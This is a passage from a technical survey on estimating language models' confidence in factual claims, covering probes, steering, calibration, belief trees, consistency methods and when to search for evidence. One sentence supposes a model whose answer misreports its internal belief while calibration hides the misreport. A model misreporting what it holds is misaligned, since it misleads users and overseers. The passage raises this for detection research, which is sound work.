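The weights of each probe define a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine here stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the result means that the probes relied on largely separate information, not that the two signals conflict. As a check, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the stated confidence remained 96 to 99% as predictable as before.

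The relationship also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction differently, as the difference between average activations in high and low cases. When the model only rated its chances, the cosine between the directions rose to 0.26 in one layer. When it rated its chances and solved the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence tended to go with wrong answers. They therefore recommend asking for confidence in a separate request.

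They then used the accuracy probe to correct the percentages the model stated. First, they collected activations for the same questions under 11 instructions, ranging from extreme caution to no caution, and subtracted the average activations when stated confidence was low from the average when it was high. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model wrote, which is called steering. With Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, steering moved the average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the multiple's size and sign.

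For each new question, the accuracy probe supplied a target percentage, and the program used the steering strength that produces this percentage on average. The expected calibration error on maths problems fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The steering adds no information about the answer. It makes the model write down roughly what the probe predicted, which helps if a person will read the reply. A program that needs a prior score can use the probe's figure directly and skip generating the 50 replies that Miao and Ungar averaged for each question. Their probe estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly, so scoring a claim from outside the model would need a new probe trained on labelled claims.

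### Is the prior score a degree of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In the usual sense, a person's credence that it will rain is a mental state that, together with their desires, explains why they take an umbrella. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean that it literally has credences. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which presupposes that models have degrees of belief to report. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not capture them.

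For a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", the simplest proposal equates the model's credence with the probability it assigns to "True" or "Yes". This ignores synonyms such as "sure" and the probability that goes to unrelated words. Adding up the synonyms' probabilities and normalising, as for the prior score, solves both problems.

Keeling and Street reject the normalised score too. The formula discards unrelated words because they express no attitude to the claim, but it also discards "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two figures, because "probably" itself expresses a probability. The score also changes when the question is rephrased, and there is no reason to treat any one phrasing as the right one.

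A prompt that offers only "(A) True" and "(B) False" leaves almost no probability for answers like "probably", but the objection to calling the score a credence still applies. The developer has ruled out the other attitudes in advance, so the score shows which answer the model favours when it has to choose. The score may still be an excellent predictor of truth, since calibration doesn't depend on whether it is called a credence.

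Keeling and Street view counting repeated answers slightly more favorably, if the program samples at a temperature of 1 and excludes no tokens. But they see no established reason why the distribution of answers should match a credence. A single stated percentage is even weaker evidence, because the model could have produced a different one by chance.

### Four conditions for an internal belief

If the answer is an uncertain guide, the activations might be a better place to look for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal pattern belief-like. All are matters of degree:

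- Accuracy: the pattern should mostly match the truth on subjects where the model can be expected to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, so that a claim and its denial receive opposite values and a paraphrase changes nothing.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it should work across subjects, from cities to medicine.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern when it produces its output.

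The conditions grew out of failures of early probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell using LLaMA 30B. The probe classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, below chance. Adding the original statements and a set of other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

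A probe by Burns and colleagues, trained on coherence instead of truth labels, did no better, with an accuracy of 50 to 57% in the reconstruction. The training rewards scores for a statement and its denial that add up to 1 and lie far apart. In two of the three layers tested, the probe had mainly learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy both requirements perfectly.

These failures illustrate a general problem. Training data must consist of settled facts, and on settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to look up online. A probe can learn any of these properties instead of truth. The coherence requirement doesn't rule them out, since the probability that a sentence is commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

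Accuracy alone would not make a probe's output a credence, even if the probe generalised perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe learns to extract whatever information predicts the labels, whether or not the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore add the condition that the model must use the information.

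Probes have improved since then, especially at handling changes in prompt format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to new statements in chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B. According to the paper, the probe may still track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

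Recent work partly supports the view that models' confidence is coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities from probes rarely obeyed the rules of probability exactly, but modest adjustments usually made them consistent. It treats these probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, without assuming that the model has one definite credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. For example, a model might give an event a 60% probability but reject a bet on it at 2 to 1. Such contradictions were much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker models, answers to different framings sometimes reflected the same internal quantity, but on different numerical scales.

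The uniformity condition is harder to meet. When Vazhentsev and colleagues applied a mean-difference probe to Llama, it ranked template sentences about cities almost perfectly (0.999) but claims from longer generated texts barely better than chance (0.57). Miao and Ungar's results raise a problem for the use condition. Steering along the confidence direction changes the percentage the model writes, but this direction tracks accuracy poorly. The accuracy direction predicts correct answers, but their experiments don't show that the model uses it when stating its confidence.

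### The case for a track record alone

Someone building a fact-checker may not need to know whether the answer reports what the model holds inside. A barometer has no beliefs about the weather, but its readings are useful because people know how often rain followed them. Keeling and Street grant that if a developer only wants calibrated estimates, it makes no difference whether credences lie behind them. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise accept that reliable measures of uncertainty can sometimes justify trust in a model without any look inside it. They give the example of an investor who makes money from an uncle's advice, regardless of what the uncle believes.

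The two approaches lead to different work when the signals conflict. Suppose the prior score is 0.9 but a probe gives 0.3 for the claim that the collapse of two dams caused the flooding in Derna. Someone who wants to know what the model holds inside would first test the probe. They would check whether it gives the claim's denial about 0.7 or reacts to the word "not", and whether its training included claims about disasters or only about cities and companies. They would also check whether the model's answer changes when the developer moves the activations along the probe's direction. If the answer stays the same, the 0.3 is like the investor's forecast in that it may be accurate, but the model doesn't act on it.

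Even a probe that passes these tests may depend on the answer. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), the probe reading for Qwen2.5-7B changed with the answer the model kept. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) raises the concern that a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may detect the model's own evaluation of an answer rather than the answer's correctness. The two usually agree, so only cases in which the model misjudges its answer can show which one the probe measures.

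Someone who relies on a track record would collect labelled claims with the same pattern, a high prior score and a low probe score. If 28 of 50 such claims are true, the Derna claim gets a score of 0.56, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. If there are too few such claims, the developer can extend Platt scaling to two inputs:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁·d + a₂·s + c))

Here s is the probe's weighted sum before conversion to a probability. The fit shows how much each signal adds to the other. If a₂ is close to zero, the probe adds little to the answer, even if it works well alone.

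The track record is the better guide for a prior score, because it gives a usable probability when the signals disagree, even if we don't know which one is the model's belief. The question of belief matters more to someone checking whether a model is deceiving its users. If the 0.3 were the model's belief, an answer of "True" would misreport it, and a calibrated 0.56 would hide the misreport.

A track record, like any correction fitted on labelled claims, may fail on other kinds of claim. The uniformity condition is appealing in practice because a representation of truth that worked the same way in every domain would let a developer apply a track record from one domain to others. Current probes are far from meeting this condition. INTRA, for example, has an AUROC of 0.87 on PopQA but 0.60 on fact-checkers' claims.

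## Can judgements on related claims correct the first one?

A track record requires labelled claims from the right field, which a developer may not have. The model's judgements on other claims are always available, and they can reveal a mistake. If a model gives a claim a score of 0.1 but gives high scores to everything that follows from it and low scores to everything that contradicts it, the 0.1 is probably the error. The simplest check of this kind compares a claim's score with that of its denial. Belief tree propagation, a method from Hou and colleagues, extends this check to a tree of related claims and calculates the probability of the first claim from all the scores in the tree.

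### Growing a tree of claims

The program first asks the model to split the claim into separate facts. For example, a sentence about the air pressure on Mount Everest and the freezing point of water there becomes two claims. If a claim contains only one fact, the model follows a list of rules and examples to choose between giving reasons and making corrections.

To give reasons, the model judges the claim and explains its verdict, so it gives reasons only for the verdict it has already reached. These reasons support the claim if the model accepted it and contradict the claim if the model rejected it. To make corrections, the model turns the claim into a question about its key detail, such as the freezing point, answers the question five times, and rewrites the claim to match each answer. Some rewritten claims may repeat the original, while others replace the detail. The program doesn't expand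 rewritten claims further, but claims that come from splitting or from reasons can get reasons or corrections of their own, down to a second level.

A separate model, trained to compare sentences, labels the logical link between the original claim and each new one. It checks whether each claim follows from the other. If both do, the claims are equivalent, and if only one does, the link is an entailment in that direction. If the model finds a contradiction in either direction, it labels the link a contradiction. The program discards new claims that have no logical link to the original. The parts of a split claim don't need this check, because the original is true exactly when all its parts are.

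Each claim except the corrected ones then gets a prior score from a short "True or False?" question. The model has just produced the corrected claims as its own answers, so the program gives them a score of 1 without asking.

### One case, multiplied out

Suppose the model gives a score of only 0.1 to the true claim that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. It then gives 0.95 to a consequence of that claim, that a star's mass affects its temperature, and 0.05 to a claim that contradicts it, that all stars have the same temperature.

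The program calculates how probable these three scores would be if the original claim were true and if it were false. In the score table built from biographies, a score under 0.2 has a probability of 0.12 for a true sentence and 0.30 for a false one. For a score of 0.9 or more, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.32.

The other numbers come from the links between the claims. If the original claim is true, its consequence must be true and the contradicting claim must be false. If the original is false, the other two could each be true or false, and the program gives each a 0.5 probability of being true.

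| | If the original claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, score 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Consequence, score 0.95 | 1 × 0.65 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 |
| Contradicting claim, score 0.05 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| Product of the three | 0.0234 | 0.0306 |
| Another consequence, score 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.485 |
| Product of all four | 0.0152 | 0.0148 |

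The program starts from even odds, so the posterior is the left-hand number divided by the sum of both. The claim's own score alone gives a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29. The two related claims raise this to 0.0234 / (0.0234 + 0.0306), or 0.43. A second consequence, perhaps that a star's energy affects its temperature, raises it to 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0148), or 0.51. If 80% of the incoming claims were true, the odds would be four times as high and this last probability would be 0.80.

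In a deeper tree, the program starts at the bottom and works up to the original claim. For each related claim, it calculates the same two products and uses them in place of the figures from the score table.

A single related claim can't move the result very far. Dividing the two columns gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds:

| Related claim | Score of 0.9 or more | Score under 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
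| Is equivalent to the original | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| Follows from the original | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Implies the original | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| Contradicts the original | 0.66 | 1.43 |

An accepted consequence counts for less than a rejected one, because false claims often have true consequences. It would take eleven accepted consequences alone to raise the claim about stars above 0.9. Corrections count for more. Hou and colleagues use separate figures for them, 0.8 if the corrected claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A correction that contradicts the original claim multiplies that claim's odds by 0.4, and one that repeats it multiplies them by 4.

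### Results with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3

Hou and colleagues tested the tree on sentences from chatbots' answers, using GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, both now several generations old. One dataset contains biographies. The other two, FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, contain many claims about science. The strongest rival, SelfCheckGPT, has the model write 20 further responses and treats a sentence that conflicts with them as doubtful. For written reasoning, the model reasoned its way to a verdict 20 times and the program combined the verdicts. The table gives the AUROC:

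| Dataset and model | Prior score | Written reasoning | SelfCheckGPT | Belief tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 0.755 | 0.563 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| FELM-Science, Llama 3 | 0.761 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 0.760 | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama 3 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.739 |

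The tree ranked sentences better than the prior score in all six comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. SelfCheckGPT was better on biographies with both models, perhaps because invented names and dates tend to change from one response to the next. Written reasoning did badly on FELM-Science because the models accepted most sentences after reasoning about them.

The improvement on FELM-Science was larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the false sentences while flagging few true ones. With GPT-3.5, this area was 0.37 for the prior score and 0.52 for the tree. False sentences are rare in this dataset, so AUROC understates the practical gain.

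In a further test, Llama 3 wrote the biographies itself and then judged the individual facts in them. The AUROC rose from 0.677 for the prior score to 0.765 for the tree. A method based on token-level uncertainty reached 0.758.

Hou and colleagues tested where the gain came from by running the tree on FELM-Science with only one way of generating claims at a time. The AUROC was 0.679 with splitting alone and 0.702 with reasons alone, both lower than the 0.755 that GPT-3.5 reached with a single question. With corrections alone it was 0.774, almost as high as the full tree's 0.791.

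Most of the gain came from corrections, for which the program asks the model an open question and compares its answers with the claim, similar to SelfCheckGPT. It doesn't ask for a True/False judgement on the corrected claim. True/False judgements on parts and reasons helped only in combination with corrections, and then by less than 2 points.

The tree also needs far more model calls than a single judgement. Suppose a sentence splits into three facts and the model corrects each one. For each fact, it chooses a procedure, writes a question, answers it five times and rewrites the fact five times, which makes 12 calls. With the split and the scores, the total is about 40 calls for one sentence, and this number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Rival methods improved little when given more time, so the tree's extra calls do help, but a system that checks hundreds of claims could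 run a search for each one instead.

The tree can fail when a claim is ambiguous. One claim, which the dataset labels as true, was that Linux had limited adoption compared with operating systems such as Windows and macOS. The model wrote two reasons why Linux is widely used and gave both high scores. The program counted them as contradictions and lowered the claim's probability. With the factors above, two such contradictions multiply the odds by 0.44. Yet all three statements can be true, since Linux is rare on personal computers and common in cloud computing. The tree cannot represent both readings of the claim, so it counts the ambiguity as evidence against it.

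### Are the errors independent?

Multiplying the factors is valid only if errors in the scores are independent, meaning that, given which claims are true, a mistaken score for one claim does not make a mistaken score for another more likely. Hou and colleagues assume that errors are "sporadic", so that a large enough tree can correct most of them.

*Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the idea that judgements on related claims can correct the first one. The researchers took facts from five databases in which each fact connects two entities, such as a person and a country, and turned each fact into a sentence. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the sentences "True" or "False". Since all the facts were true, every "False" was an error. For each entity, the researchers calculated the share of its facts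 that the model judged true and compared it with the shares for connected entities.

Connected entities had similar shares. The similarity was often around 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and in every database it was higher than for randomly chosen entities. In one database, the model knew a group of countries well and a group of historical footballers and their matches less well. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because a fact that connects two entities counts towards the shares of both. If an entity has only two facts, each one determines half its share. However, this overlap is unlikely to explain whole regions of strong and weak knowledge. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the models accepted none of the facts about many entities in specialised databases on medicines and politics.

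A tree about an obscure footballer would therefore contain several scores that are wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, a second consequence always gets the same score as the first and adds no information. Its factor should then be 1 instead of 1.34, and the probability of the claim about stars should stay at 0.43 instead of rising to 0.51. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence, so the tree tends to give its scores too much weight.

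The tree also leaves out links between the related claims. In an example from Hou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave a high score to a false sentence about the historian Adiele Afigbo. The program generated three corrected versions of his date of death, which rightly lowered the sentence's probability. But GPT-3.5 also rated all three versions as likely to be true, with scores of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88, even though at most one can be true if they name different dates.

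The program does not use that fact. It multiplies the odds of the original date by 0.4 three times, which lowers its probability from 50% to 6%. If at most one of the three dates can be true, the same answers give the original date a probability of at least 20%. The tree's conclusion is correct here, but its confidence is too high.

Some errors never produce a conflict. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, but at least as many of these constant errors. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on them. If a claim repeats such an error, the correction step will repeat it too, and the tree will multiply the odds of the false claim by 4.

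The same study found that different models often make different constant errors. Adding information from a second model's internal activity considerably improved detection of these errors in three model families. This suggests having a second model answer a belief tree's open questions, so that an error in the first model's knowledge doesn't appear throughout the tree. A developer can also fit a Platt curve to the tree's results on labelled claims. A slope below 1 would correct for double counting on average, though not for any particular tree.

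### Consistency without accuracy

Two earlier methods also compared a claim with related ones, but they looked for the most consistent set of verdicts instead of calculating a probability. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 explain why a claim was true and also why it was false. For the claim that war cannot have a tie, one explanation was that there is always a victor and a loser. The model then judged each explanation and its denial. If it accepted one and rejected the other, the program kept the explanation. Otherwise, the model explained the explanation in turn, and the program dropped the branch if no further explanation passed the same test.

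Each remaining explanation receives a weight that depends on how differently the model scored it and its denial:

weight = (p(True | explanation) − p(True | denial)) / (p(True | explanation) + p(True | denial))

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.8. The logical links between statements also have weights. A standard algorithm then labels every statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied conditions. The original claim's label is the verdict.

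The method raised GPT-3's accuracy on CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things, from 60% with a direct question to 85%. On two sets of common-sense claims, accuracy rose from 58% to 73% and from 54% to 70%. On the first common-sense set, accuracy was 61% with one level of explanations in the tree and 72.5% with two, but a third level did not raise it further (72.4%). Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to explanations that drift off topic or repeat each other. Repetition would also be expected if the errors are not independent.

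The gains did not carry over to chatbots' claims. When Hou and colleagues ran maieutic prompting on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, its F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the plain prior score. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours the prior score, because they chose the best threshold for each scored method on the test data. Maieutic prompting gives only a verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust. Accuracy was almost the same for the two methods, at 83% and 82%.

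Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built much larger networks, with more than 350 statements per question on average. They tested a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, most of them about school science. Their program, REFLEX, turns each option into a claim, asks the model for statements that would imply it, and repeats this for those statements. It also adds denials of the statements. Changing a judgement carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, as does breaking a logical rule. The program looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

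| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the judgements satisfy. It rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy hardly changed. When two judgements conflict, the program changes the one the model is less confident about, which can be the correct one. For example, the model wrongly accepted that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but the program reversed that judgement to make it consistent with the other two.

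Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that the system got wrong. In about 30% of them, the program failed to correct a false judgement because the model was confident in it or there was little evidence against it. In another 30%, the model had not generated an important rule. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive without, the system chose a lung because the network did not include the fact that a person can live with only one.

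GPT-3's accuracy on direct questions was not far above 50%, while the model in REFLEX was already right at least three quarters of the time. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but related claims may help most when the first judgement is poor. If so, the improvements for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably overstate what a current model would gain.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* points out that checking claims in pairs doesn't guarantee that the whole set is consistent. Suppose a model is certain, for each pair among three claims, that exactly one of the two is true. Each judgement is possible by itself, but they can't all be correct, because at least two of the three claims must have the same truth value.

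The more recent *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses logic for a narrower purpose, to connect a model's answer with its judgement of that answer. If the model judges its answer correct, the answer and the judgement are either both right or both wrong. If it judges the answer incorrect, exactly one of them is right. The detector learns from the model's internal activity for both and uses this rule to connect them, which improves the detection of false answers. The rule always holds, unlike the links in a belief tree, which another model has to estimate. But a detector of this kind needs access to the model's activations.

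### Arguments with their own scores

Freedman and colleagues do not need a verdict before the reasons, because their formula adjusts a starting value using the model's ratings of one argument for the claim and one against it. A larger version adds an argument for and against each of these two, for six in total.

They tested the method with seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets cover common misconceptions, questions that require several steps, and medical cases. Averaged over all models and sets, the accuracies were:

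| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct True/False question | 66% |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 66% |
| Written reasoning | 68% |
| Two arguments, starting value 0.5 | 60% |
| Two arguments, starting from the stated confidence | 66% |

Using the arguments alone was less accurate than asking the model directly. When the program started from the model's stated confidence, adding the arguments barely changed accuracy (66.0%, compared with 65.7% for the stated confidence alone), and six arguments did no better than two. The pattern was similar with a larger model, GPT-4o. On the medical claims, it was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 74% with two arguments and a neutral start, and 83% with two arguments and its own confidence as the start.

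A model can write a convincing argument for almost any claim, which may explain why the ratings add so little. For the claim about Kepler's works, the model rated both arguments highly. When both ratings are high, the difference between them depends on small errors in each.

The method lets a person see which argument decided the verdict and change its rating, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. In one example, the system rejected a true claim because of an opposing argument rated 0.9. When a reader noticed the argument's faulty reasoning and lowered its rating to 0.5, the verdict changed to "True". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising a supporting argument's rating can never lower the claim's result. These corrections are useful for a fact-checker with human reviewers, but the reviewer must supply them.

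### Neighbouring facts as a test of knowledge

The studies by Sahu and colleagues suggest another use for related claims. If a model's knowledge comes in clusters, its answers to questions about the same subject indicate how much it knows there, even if none of them implies or contradicts the claim. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned this idea into a score. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight questions on related facts with known answers. The model answers each question repeatedly, and the score is:

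score = share correct on the main question × geometric mean of the shares correct on the neighbouring questions

If a model always gets the main question right and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the geometric mean of the three neighbouring rates is the cube root of 0.36, so the score is 0.71. A single neighbouring question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

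The study measures how stable a model's correct answers are. In a preliminary test, Qwen3-30B answered each of 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading material, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong answer. A confidence estimate based on agreement among the 30 original answers would have been at its maximum for every question.

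For the main test, Xu and colleagues took the facts that a model always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. With one piece of misleading material from other chatbots, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Model | Highest-scoring facts | Lowest-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
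| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The difference of about 10 points appears in all four models and in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, but not under every condition. When the misleading material came from sources of varying authority and OLMo 2 reasoned in writing first, the losses were almost equal, at 21.9 and 22.6 points.

The comparison included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so the score separated stable knowledge from fragile knowledge. The results therefore do not show that neighbouring facts can identify false claims. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to the neighbouring questions, which a system rarely has for a new claim. The score's derivation assumes that answers to neighbouring questions are independent when the model has a coherent grasp of the subject, although the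 score only needs to rank facts.

Checking what the model knows about a subject could show how much weight to give its prior score. Before relying on 0.9 for the claim about the dams at Derna, a system could ask the model which country Derna is in and when the flood happened, and compare the replies with a database. A developer could then recalibrate separately for subjects where the model answers such questions well and subjects where it answers them badly. Unlike the judgements in a belief tree, these replies are checked against an outside source. But they don't show whether this particular claim is true, so a false claim about a well-known subject could still keep its high score.

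## When is the judgement enough to skip the search for evidence?

A search may only confirm the model's answer about a well-known fact, but the model's answer about an obscure fact may be little better than a guess. Whether to search depends on how likely the judgement is to be wrong, how much a search would lower that likelihood, how serious an error would be, and what resources a search would use.

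### A rule based on costs

Let e₀ be the probability that the verdict is wrong without a search, e₁ the probability that it is wrong after one, C the cost of an error and s the cost of a search. Answering at once has an expected cost of e₀ × C, and searching first has an expected cost of e₁ × C + s. Searching is therefore cheaper when

(e₀ − e₁) × C > s

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 units, a search carries a penalty of 0.5, and 8% of verdicts after a search are wrong. A search is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an error by more than 0.05 (0.5/10). The system should therefore skip the search only if the first judgement has at most a 0.13 probability of being wrong (0.08 + 0.05), which means a prior score of at least 0.87 for "True" or at most 0.13 for "False".

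The scores used to decide whether to skip the search must be recalibrated. At a base rate of 50%, the highest raw scores in Hou and colleagues' table corresponded to a probability of only 67%, so the system would have to search for evidence on every claim. At a base rate of 80%, the same scores would correspond to 89%, and the system could skip the search for about 58% of claims.

The threshold also depends on the quality of the search. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested was right only 65% of the time after a single search, even though it searched only small stores of relevant evidence. That 35% error rate would lower the threshold from 0.87 to 0.60. Programs that planned questions or sent follow-up queries raised s, because they made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, but they didn't consistently improve accuracy,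 so e₁ stayed about the same.

A low score doesn't always justify a search either. If the model is guessing about a village (e₀ = 0.5) and almost nothing about the village is online (e₁ = 0.46), a search saves 0.4 units but costs 0.5. Developers should therefore estimate e₁ separately for different kinds of claims.

The two errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the penalty is 10 units for accepting a false claim, 2 for rejecting a true one, and 0.5 for each search, and that a search leaves an 8% error rate for both true and false claims. The system should then skip the search only when it can accept the claim at a score of 0.93 or more, or reject it at 0.49 or less.

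### How much a search adds

The difference between e₀ and e₁ varies widely. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured it in *FActScore* for biographies written by three chatbots. Human annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT then judged the same facts, first with only the question "True or False?" and then with five passages from the person's Wikipedia page added.

| Author of the biographies | Supported facts, according to annotators | ChatGPT's estimate without passages | ChatGPT's estimate with passages | F1 on unsupported facts without passages | F1 on unsupported facts with passages |
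|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted far too many facts from the first two chatbots. For PerplexityAI, ChatGPT's estimate of the total was almost right because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts largely cancelled out, but its F1 score was only 0.25. A developer who compares only the totals would miss these errors.

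The comparison favours retrieval because the program was given the right person's page to search, but the passages still didn't correct every error. Without passages, one judging model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. The model still accepted the claim when given passages.

Current models have much more factual knowledge than ChatGPT had in 2023. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about topics such as history, medicine and common misconceptions. The model judged 92 correctly without tools and 93 with web search. At one search per claim, it would have taken 95 searches to reduce the number of errors by one, so searching for every claim would be worthwhile only if avoiding an error were worth more than 95 searches. In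 the example above, it is worth 20. The one-claim difference could easily be chance, but search can improve little when the model is already right 97% of the time.

Political claims are harder. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact journalists had rated on a six-point scale. Without search, standard models had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 for each label) of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search brought moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's articles are online. When the models received summaries of those articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model could copy it. A new claim has no such article, so we can't expect e₁ to be that low for it.

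Whether searching helps can also depend on the kind of claim. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) reports no gain from search on FEVER-v2, whose claims come from Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues note that the same approach improved verdicts on political claims. Always searching would therefore waste money on some claims, while never searching would cause avoidable errors on others.

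### FIRE: a verdict or another query

FIRE lets the model decide at each step whether to give a verdict or write another Google query. Once it reaches a maximum number of searches, the model must give a verdict.

In early tests, models often repeated a query even when told to look for something new. Xie and colleagues therefore made the program stop when two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut search costs by about a third on their development set, with no loss of accuracy.

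They then compared FIRE with other systems on 559 claims from three datasets. One of these systems, SAFE, makes five searches for every claim. The table below shows searches per claim, calculated from the reported costs at about a tenth of a cent per search. The other columns give the F1 score on false claims.

| System and model | Searches per claim | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
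| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | 5.0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o | 0 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

FIRE's reported 16.5-fold saving in search costs was with GPT-4o-mini; with GPT-4o, the saving was about 5.5-fold. Searching improved GPT-4o's results only on FacTool-QA, and its results on the other two datasets were slightly better without it. GPT-4o-mini benefited from searching on all three datasets, yet it searched only a third as often as GPT-4o. Under the cost rule, the less knowledgeable model should search more, so GPT-4o-mini was evidently too confident in its own answers.

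Written reasoning seems to have contributed to this confidence, but it did not make the model consistently better at spotting false claims. GPT-4o-mini searched three times as often, about once per claim, when told not to write out its reasoning. Its F1 on false claims fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck but rose from 0.53 to 0.57 on FELM-WK.

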